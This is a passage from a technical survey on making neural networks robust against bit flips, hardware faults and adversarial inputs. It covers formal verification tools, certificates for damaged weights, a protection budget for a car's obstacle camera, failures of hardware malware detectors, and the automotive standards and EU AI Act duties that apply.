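Most current tools track how each neuron depends on the input. In the example, they would record that $a = 2x$ and $b = x$, and find that $a - b = x$ exactly. They lose precision only at a ReLU whose input $z$ can be either negative or positive. If $z$ ranges from −1 to 1, they bound the output from above by the line $(z+1)/2$. At $z = 0$ the line allows an output of 0.5, but the true output is 0.

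Branch and bound removes this error by splitting the problem. The tool treats $z < 0$ and $z \geq 0$ as separate cases, and the ReLU is a straight line in each. Twenty uncertain neurons can produce more than a million cases, so tools try to settle most cases early.

Integer programming describes the same choice with a variable $d$ that must be 0 or 1. For a ReLU with output $y$ and an input $z$ between $l$ and $u$, where $l$ is negative and $u$ positive, the conditions are

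$$y \geq 0, \quad y \geq z, \quad y \leq u\,d, \quad y \leq z - l(1-d).$$

The conditions force $y = z$ if $d = 1$ and $y = 0$ if $d = 0$. A standard solver then searches for an input that satisfies all the conditions and gives the wrong label. Tools based on satisfiability solvers also search over the on or off state of each neuron. When they find an impossible combination of states, they record the reason and skip other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

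With enough time and exact arithmetic, these methods return either a proof or a disturbance that causes a failure. Interval and linear bounds without splitting are much faster but sometimes return neither.

### A formula for inputs and weights together

Tsai and colleagues, whose joint attack on inputs and weights appeared in the previous section, also proved a bound on the damage. It concerns the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and another class's. If every input value can change by $\epsilon_x$ and every weight in one layer before the last by $\epsilon_w$, then

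$$\text{loss of margin} \leq D\,A\,\big(\epsilon_w S + \epsilon_x B\,(R + d\,\epsilon_w)\big).$$

$R$ is the damaged layer's norm, here the largest total size of the weights entering any of its neurons. $B$ is the product of the norms of all earlier layers, and $A$ is the product for the layers between the damaged one and the last. $S$ is the total size of the activations entering the damaged layer, $d$ is the number of inputs to each of its neurons, and $D$ measures how much the two classes' final weights differ. The label cannot change if, for every other class, the original margin exceeds this bound. A second theorem covers damage to all layers at once.

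For the two-neuron network, with the score as its margin, $D = 2$, $A = B = 1$, $S = 0.5$, $R = 2$ and $d = 1$. The formula bounds the loss by 2 × (0.125 + 0.225) = 0.7, compared with 0.55 from interval bounds and a true worst loss of 0.3. The formula is looser than the interval bound here because it treats both neurons as if they had the larger weight.

Multiplying norms makes the bound far looser in deep networks. If a neuron has 100 inputs and its weights have an average absolute value of 0.1, those absolute values sum to 10. Ten such layers give a factor of 10¹⁰, so the bound would allow a pixel change of 8/255 to move a score by hundreds of millions. In a real network, positive and negative weights partly cancel, many ReLUs output zero, and an error seldom grows by the maximum amount at every layer. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) criticises an earlier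 bound by Tsai's group, which covers weights alone, for making the same worst-case assumption at every layer. A loose bound can still help in training, where Tsai and colleagues used theirs as a penalty.

### Certificates for damaged weights

Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues developed a certificate for weights in 2020. For a given input, they calculated how far the weights could move without changing the label, with one limit for all the weights in a layer. They also used it to improve quantization, where a shared limit fits because rounding moves every weight by at most half a step. A shared limit suits bit flips poorly because flipping the top bit of one 8-bit weight moves it 128 steps, and the certificate would have to cover every weight in the layer moving that far.

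Proofs about weights are also harder in principle. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, explains that when only the inputs are uncertain, the network multiplies uncertain values by known weights, whereas uncertain weights multiply activations that are themselves uncertain. Without ReLUs, a network with known weights is a linear function, which is easy to check over a range of inputs. Wurm proves that letting the weights vary, even within tiny ranges, makes the problem as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution.

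Bit flips avoid this difficulty because there are finitely many of them and each leaves a network with known weights, but their number makes checking them all difficult. A digit classifier with five hidden layers of 100 neurons has about 120,000 weights and biases. There are 162 ways to flip up to four bits in one 8-bit parameter, which gives about 19 million damaged networks to check for every image.

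*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool that checks many flips together. It replaces one parameter with a range covering all its possible flipped values and calculates linear bounds on the output. If the proof fails, it splits the range and tries again, then passes any unresolved parameters to an integer-programming solver. In a comparison on sampled parameters of 8-bit networks, the steps before the solver took about 15 GPU-hours, against 488 for checking each flip separately.

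On the five-layer classifier, with 4-bit to 8-bit parameters, 360 tasks covered every weight and bias. The tool proved 296, found a harmful flip in ten and reached the one-hour time limit in 54. In two-thirds of the tasks the image could also vary slightly, so those proofs cover bit flips and image changes together.

The results were much worse for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. All the tested properties held before any bits were flipped. With up to four flips in one parameter, BFAVerifier proved only 14 of 165 tasks and found a harmful flip in 133. On average, at least 98% of the parameters were safe, but a single unsafe one is enough to break a property. The properties also cover wide ranges of flight conditions, which probably makes each flip more likely to violate them.

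A guarantee for one damaged parameter fits a single particle strike better than an attack, because the physical attacks on quantized classifiers described earlier often used 20 or more flips, spread over different weights. The five-layer network has 7.2 billion pairs of parameters, and Zhang and colleagues leave grouping them for checking to future work. Their proofs also exclude flips in the scale that a layer's weights share.

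### Randomized smoothing and limited sensitivity

Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, works for networks too large for exact methods. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote cannot change greatly. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has a probability of at least $p$, which must exceed one half, the label is safe against any change shorter than

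$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all colour values.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25 and all 1,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label. Then $p$ is at least 99.3%, with 99.9% confidence, and $r$ is about 0.62. An attacker who changes all 3,072 colour values by 3/255 makes a total change longer than $r$, so the certificate does not cover the usual limit of 8/255.

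The guarantee is statistical and applies to the vote, not to the network's answer for a single image. It also requires 1,000 runs per image, which would take the object detector mentioned earlier about 25 seconds per frame.

Another approach limits a network's sensitivity by design. If training keeps every layer from enlarging any change, the product of the layers' factors cannot exceed 1 at any depth. The margin then gives a safe distance for each input. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, this guarantee takes the least computation of any available, because one ordinary run of the network is enough. It covers changed inputs, but a flipped weight could break the limit it depends on.

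### What the tools of 2026 can handle

The best recent comparison is the annual contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample.

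Verification depends more on how many inputs vary than on how many weights the network has. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 tasks on image-generating networks with 0.5 to 68 million parameters, where only five inputs varied. It also settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks, which also have five inputs, in about two minutes or less each, though some had originally taken days. On CIFAR-100 classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, where all 3,072 colour values varied, it settled 160 of 200 tasks, but the organisers had already removed the easiest cases.

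The table shows results for networks trained to make proofs easier. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which α,β-CROWN proved that the network's label stays correct under every allowed perturbation.

| Dataset and limit on each colour value | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
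| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench scores 73.71% under attack at 8/255, more than twice the certified figure. Slow verification explains little of that gap, because only 1.34% of the images were undecided. Most of it seems to come from the training, which left the certified network with a clean accuracy of 57%.

Transformers remain difficult to verify. The competition's vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters and an input perturbation limit of 1/255. Their designers had also cut the number of layers and replaced layer normalization to make verification easier. A language model with seven billion parameters has about 90,000 times as many. The competition's tasks varied only inputs. For weights, the largest network that Zhang and colleagues checked in full is the five-layer digit classifier. They tested networks with up to 5,120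 hidden neurons, but only on samples of the parameters.

### What a certificate leaves out

A proof covers only the set of disturbances it was derived for. A certificate for pixel changes of up to 8/255 does not cover stickers, fog or a rotated camera, and a certificate for errors in stored weights does not cover a faulty multiplier. A certificate for altered inputs no longer applies if a bit in the weights flips after the check, because the device is then running a different network.

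Because of rounding, a proof may also not hold for the deployed program. Many verifiers use exact real arithmetic in their proofs, while the device uses floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues had to hold the software version and processor constant when checking counterexamples, because results very close to a decision boundary can change with such details. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) is about the difficulties of verifying networks as deployed.

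The checker itself can give a wrong result because of a bug or a hardware fault. In the competition, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 incorrect or unsupported results, and the winner had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its team built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Some competition tasks have answers known in advance so that such errors can be caught, but most do not.

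It is safer for the verifier to output its proof, so that a separate, simpler program can check each step. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, note that existing proof-producing verifiers could not handle the simplified networks that make large problems manageable. Their method produces two proofs, one that the simplified network is safe and one that it covers everything the original can do. Running the proof checker on a second machine would also guard against a hardware fault in the first.

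Most image certificates apply only to inputs close to the images already checked. A certified accuracy of 35% on test images estimates the share of similar images on which the network will be certifiably correct, but it does not guarantee the answer for the next frame from a car's camera. That frame needs its own check within 33 milliseconds. Interval bounds or a network with limited sensitivity may be fast enough, but an exact search, which can take 1,000 seconds, is too slow.

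## Designing and certifying a whole system

A product has to withstand all of these disturbances with limited time, energy and money. One example is a driver-assistance camera that detects obstacles and brakes if the driver does not react. If its network takes 25.5 milliseconds per frame and has a deadline of 33 milliseconds, like the object detector described earlier, 7.5 milliseconds remain for all the protections together. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 0.9 metres in one 33-millisecond frame.

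### A protection budget for one camera

A camera error can cause harm in two ways, by making the vehicle brake for nothing or by making it fail to brake when it should. Engineers start from these hazards and work back to the disturbances that could cause them. The table lists a protection for each disturbance, with the protection's overhead taken from the measurements in earlier sections.

| Disturbance | Protection | Cost | What gets through |
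|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation flips a stored weight | Error-correcting code (ECC) | 12.5% more storage, 3–10% more time | Some words with three or more flips |
| A multiplier gives a wrong result | Checksums on matrix products | 6–13% more time | Errors outside matrix products |
| An activation becomes implausibly large | Range limits | 0.5% more computation | Wrong values within the limits |
| An attacker flips chosen weight bits | Hashes of the most sensitive layers | Under 1% more time | Flips in the other layers |
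| An attacker makes faint changes to the image | Adversarial training | About 11 times the training computation, some ordinary accuracy | Many attacked images, and all kinds of change not used in training |
| Snow, glare or a dirty lens | Radar as a second sensor | Extra hardware | Conditions that defeat both sensors |
| A chip fails permanently | A second chip | Twice the hardware and power | Faults that both chips share |

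At the top of each range, the first four protections add about 6.2 milliseconds, for a total of 31.7, which just meets the deadline. Running the network twice on one chip would miss it, so full duplication needs a second chip working in parallel.

The total is only a first estimate, because researchers measured the ECC slowdown on a workstation GPU and the checksums on language models. The number format also matters, because with integer arithmetic the checksums need no allowance for rounding, but range limits are much less effective.

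Stickers on a sign can still fool the network, and nothing in the table would reveal a backdoor planted during training or a malicious circuit in the chip. An attacker who knows which layers the device hashes can search the other layers for bits that would do damage if flipped.

### Deciding where to handle an error

In cross-layer design, engineers choose a system's protections together instead of leaving each team to protect its own part. For example, if a particle flips the top bit of a weight, ECC can repair it when the chip next reads the memory. Without ECC, a hash can detect the change, and the device can reload the weights. A network trained to tolerate bit errors may give the right answer anyway. If all of these fail, the braking software can still avoid braking for an obstacle that the radar does not detect.

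Protecting against the same error twice can waste resources. A network that tolerates errors in 1% of its bits can run from low-voltage memory and save about 30% of the energy per memory access. If the designer keeps the voltage high and adds ECC, the product needs extra storage and saves none of that energy. The overlap may be worthwhile against an attacker, since Rahaman and Bhunia's networks withstood far more deliberately chosen bit flips with both protections than with either alone.

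It is more dangerous when each team assumes another has handled the error. Chen and colleagues assumed that ECC or parity protected the memory when they tested range limits, so their results do not justify removing that protection. Likewise, a system that uses checksums on matrix products needs something else to protect the stored weights.

Dave and colleagues describe TE-Drop, which divides the handling of timing errors well between the hardware and the network. When a multiplying unit finishes too late, a circuit detects the delay and gives it a clock cycle taken from the next unit in the column. That next unit passes the sum on without adding its own product. The rest of the grid does not have to wait, and the result lacks only one term out of many, which the network usually tolerates. Pruning uses up the same tolerance, so a designer who combines the two needs to test them together.

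Their 2022 design method, outlined earlier, fits such techniques into an order of work. The search over chip designs uses a library that lists each component's reliability and security costs beside its speed and energy. The next steps are:

1. Add circuits that bypass broken units and detect timing errors.
2. Strengthen the most vulnerable parts of the circuit against radiation.
3. Test each manufactured chip and map its permanent faults.
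4. Assign the least important weights to the faulty units, and retrain the network if that is not enough.
5. Set the range limits last, once the weights are final.

Runtime monitoring and input filters come next. Adversarial training may reduce fault tolerance, so the fault tests belong after it, on the network that will ship.

The library is the hardest part to put into practice. Energy use adds up across components, but security does not, because an attacker can ignore nine strong components and attack the weak tenth. A search that adds up security scores could therefore choose a design with one fatal weakness.

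In *Systemization of Knowledge* (2023), Zhang, Hussain and colleagues reviewed defences against adversarial inputs, poisoned models and injected faults, and concluded that defences designed together with the hardware outperform those built in software alone. This gives some support to joint design, but two of the reviewers, Javaheripi and Koushanfar, also designed HASHTAG, so they were partly judging their own approach.

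*DeepFense* (2017) is an early example. It uses statistical checks to detect abnormal inputs while the network runs, and its design tool searches for the most robust configuration within given limits on time, energy and memory. That would suit a camera that has about a millisecond for the check. But special hardware only makes such a check faster, and it would still have to withstand adaptive attacks.

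### Placing layers on different chips

A car may have several processors, and which network layers run on which processor could affect reliability as well as speed. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice for five image classifiers, using simulated versions of two accelerators, the energy-saving Eyeriss and the high-performance SIMBA.

Their software first flips bits in one layer at a time and records the average loss of accuracy. An evolutionary search then tries many ways of dividing the layers between the chips. It rejects a division if another is better on time, energy or expected accuracy loss and no worse on the other two. Each chip may run at most three separate stretches of layers, which limits how often data moves between chips.

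The most sensitive layer was the first in ResNet18, the last in VGG16 and one in between in MobileNetV2, so a fixed rule such as protecting the first layer would not work.

The main test flipped one bit in 10% of the 16-bit values, a bit error rate of about 0.6%. This rate is plausible for memory at very low voltage but far above anything radiation causes on the ground. Average accuracy was 57.3% with the new method and 47.5% with an existing one that considers only time and energy. When only 1% of the values had a flipped bit, the new method improved accuracy by between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points.

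Debnath and colleagues report average overheads of 2.4% in time and 3.3% in energy, calculated from the totals for all five networks. The slowest network, VGG16, therefore dominates these averages. Averaging the five percentages instead gives 5.5% and 4.8%. SqueezeNet, which gained the most accuracy, took 14.8% longer. The same percentage overhead would use 3.8 milliseconds, about half the camera's allowance.

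It is also unclear why the method works. Moving a sensitive layer to another chip should help only if that chip makes fewer errors, but the paper gives no separate error rate for each chip. A designer would need to measure both chips before relying on the reported gain. The study also excludes attackers and permanent faults.

### Backups and monitors that fail

Two chips running the same network protect against one chip failing, but both will misread the same altered sign, and their agreement may make the wrong answer look more trustworthy. Two different networks help only when they make different mistakes. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million, but if the second network also misses half of the obstacles the first one misses, that rises to one in 2,000. Kelly and colleagues found that different models often failed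 on the same variant of a question, so engineers should measure this overlap. Radar is a better backup in this respect because it does not depend on the same image.

Monitors can also cause harm by raising false alarms. The camera processes about 109,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags one frame in 100,000 would raise about one false alarm an hour. If each alarm made the car brake, the monitor would be a hazard, and an attacker could trigger it. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces this problem but delays the response.

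A monitor can also break. In *Silent Blindness*, Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in hardware malware detectors, small classifiers that read a processor's event counters and flag suspicious programs. Most of these detectors were decision trees, rule sets or linear models, so the study's percentages do not carry over to deep networks. But a car's intrusion monitor would do a similar job and could fail in much the same ways.

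The researchers introduced one fault at a time, either by fixing a decision at one value or by flipping a bit of a stored parameter. They called a fault an evasion fault if it lowered the detector's malware detection rate by at least five percentage points. The table compares two detectors that each read four counters.

| | Decision tree | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Possible faults | 3,910 | 25 |
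| Evasion faults | 3.9% | 28% |
| Faults that caused many more false alarms | Not given | 44% |
| Faults with almost no effect on either error rate | 51.5% | None |
| Malware caught after the worst fault | 36.9% | 0% |

The linear model's decision depends entirely on a few weights, so almost any fault matters. When the designers cut the number of counters from 16 to two to save hardware, the share of evasion faults in this type of model rose from 18.8% to 46.7%.

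The tree has the opposite weakness. It can be broken without anyone noticing. Confirming a change of 0.1 points in an error rate would take more than 70,000 labelled programs, which a detector in use does not have. Most of these hidden faults do little harm alone, but they can accumulate, and the average error rates may hide changes in how the detector treats particular kinds of malware. An engineer can look for the faults by checking the circuit directly, for instance by comparing it with a copy.

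Ten detectors with equal votes were much more robust, lowering the share of evasion faults in 26 of 27 comparisons, usually to zero. Giving some detectors more weight raised the share in two cases, because one faulty detector with a heavy vote can decide the result. Ten detectors also take about ten times the silicon and improve ordinary detection by only one to six points, so a designer looking only at accuracy would reject them.

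Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues also looked for a solution that needs less area. They predict that protecting 16 of the decision tree's 115 units would reduce the worst loss from 60.1 to 3.3 points, using extra area equal to 35% of the detector's. The prediction assumes perfect correction and relies on estimated areas, and nobody has yet built the protected circuit.

Correcting a unit's errors by majority vote takes about 2.3 times its area, while detecting them with a duplicate takes 1.15 times. Detecting errors is often enough for a malware detector, because the computer can switch to scanning in software. A car's camera can warn the driver and switch itself off, but that is safe only if the driver has time to react.

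### What the standards cover

Car standards divide these problems by cause. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. Engineers grade each hazard from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. For grade D, the target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. A separate target covers latent faults, which, like those in the malware detectors, stay hidden in a safety mechanism until it is needed.

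ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera system that fails to detect a pedestrian in snow. Deliberate attacks fall under a third standard, ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), which covers cybersecurity. A flipped bit in a weight therefore falls under ISO 26262 if a particle caused it and under ISO/SAE 21434 if an attacker did, so different teams may be responsible for the same fault.

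ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles and covers the choice of training data. ISO publishes a PAS, or publicly available specification, when a need is urgent and a full standard is not ready. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in safety functions across all industries. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements that a product could be certified against.

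For security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by when in the system's life they occur. Its main categories for classifiers are evasion (altered inputs), poisoning and attacks on privacy. A team can use the taxonomy to check that its list of threats is complete, but it doesn't define a standard that a system must meet.

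### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It treats accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. The robustness paragraph covers errors and faults and mentions backup plans. The cybersecurity paragraph covers attempts to exploit a system's weaknesses, including poisoning and adversarial examples. Neither sets a numerical limit, such as an acceptable failure rate.

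These duties do not yet apply as of December 2026. They start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the duties and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

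A system that follows the harmonised standards counts as meeting the requirements those standards cover. As of October 2026, the European Parliament lists only one such standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The rest are still in development, so manufacturers have no harmonised standard for showing that a network is robust enough.

Cars fall under vehicle approval law, which is listed in Section B of Annex I. The European Union explains that Section B products are mostly not directly subject to the Act. Instead, the laws for each sector will "in due course" adopt requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15. The camera's maker therefore has to follow changes in vehicle law and cannot treat August 2028 as a firm deadline. UN Regulation No. 155 already requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity to get new vehicles approved.

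The amended Act also narrows "safety component" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Emergency braking would meet that definition, but a system meant only for convenience would not. For products under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, proof of conformity with that law can count towards the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but it would not show that the product tolerates hardware faults.

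### Arguing against chance and against an attacker

A failure-rate target works for random faults because they strike bits regardless of how much harm a flip would do. Suppose the camera's network has 31 million 8-bit weights in memory without ECC. At the rate of neutron strikes given earlier, the weights would have about one bit flip every 35 days. If one bit in four million were critical, roughly the share estimated for OPT-125M, the rate of critical flips would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, some 30 times lower than the grade D target.

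The figure of one in four million is irrelevant if an attacker can flip a chosen bit. No stable rate of attacks can replace it, since the rate depends on who wants to attack and what tools they have. Random faults also occur independently in each car, whereas one successful attack may work on every car with the same weights. Security engineers therefore estimate how difficult an attack is, including the time, skill, equipment and access it needs.

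The two approaches can lead to different choices of what to protect. Suppose one fault in 1,000 in unit A lowers a detector's accuracy by 60 points and the rest have no effect, while every fault in unit B lowers it by one point. If faults are random and equally likely in both units, the average loss is 0.06 points for a fault in A and one point for a fault in B, so the designer should protect B. An attacker would pick the worst fault in A, so a designer guarding against attacks should protect A. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues recommend calculating both answers. For the worst case, their algorithm finds the lowest limit on damage that the budget allows, then protects every unit in which some fault would exceed that limit.

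A safety case can bring these calculations together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the camera, the main claim might be that unwanted braking and missed obstacles are rare enough on the roads where the car may use it. Four supporting arguments would need different evidence:

- **Random faults:** failure rates from particle-beam tests and fault injection, including faults in the monitors.
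- **Difficult conditions:** road tests in snow, glare and darkness, with an estimate of how often each occurs.
- **Attacks:** a stated limit on what the attacker can do, such as having no way to run a program on the car's computer, supported by attempts to break that limit and by adaptive attacks on the network.
- **Combinations:** tests of altered images on a network that already has faulty weights, and of the backup when the camera is wrong.

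The same protection may appear in several of these arguments and fail in only one. If a safety case had relied on ECC to protect one of the affected graphics cards against both radiation and Rowhammer, GPUThor would have refuted the Rowhammer claim in 2026 but not the radiation claim. The engineers would then have to find another defence against Rowhammer or show that no attacker can run a program on the card. They could do this quickly only if the safety case recorded which claims depend on ECC.
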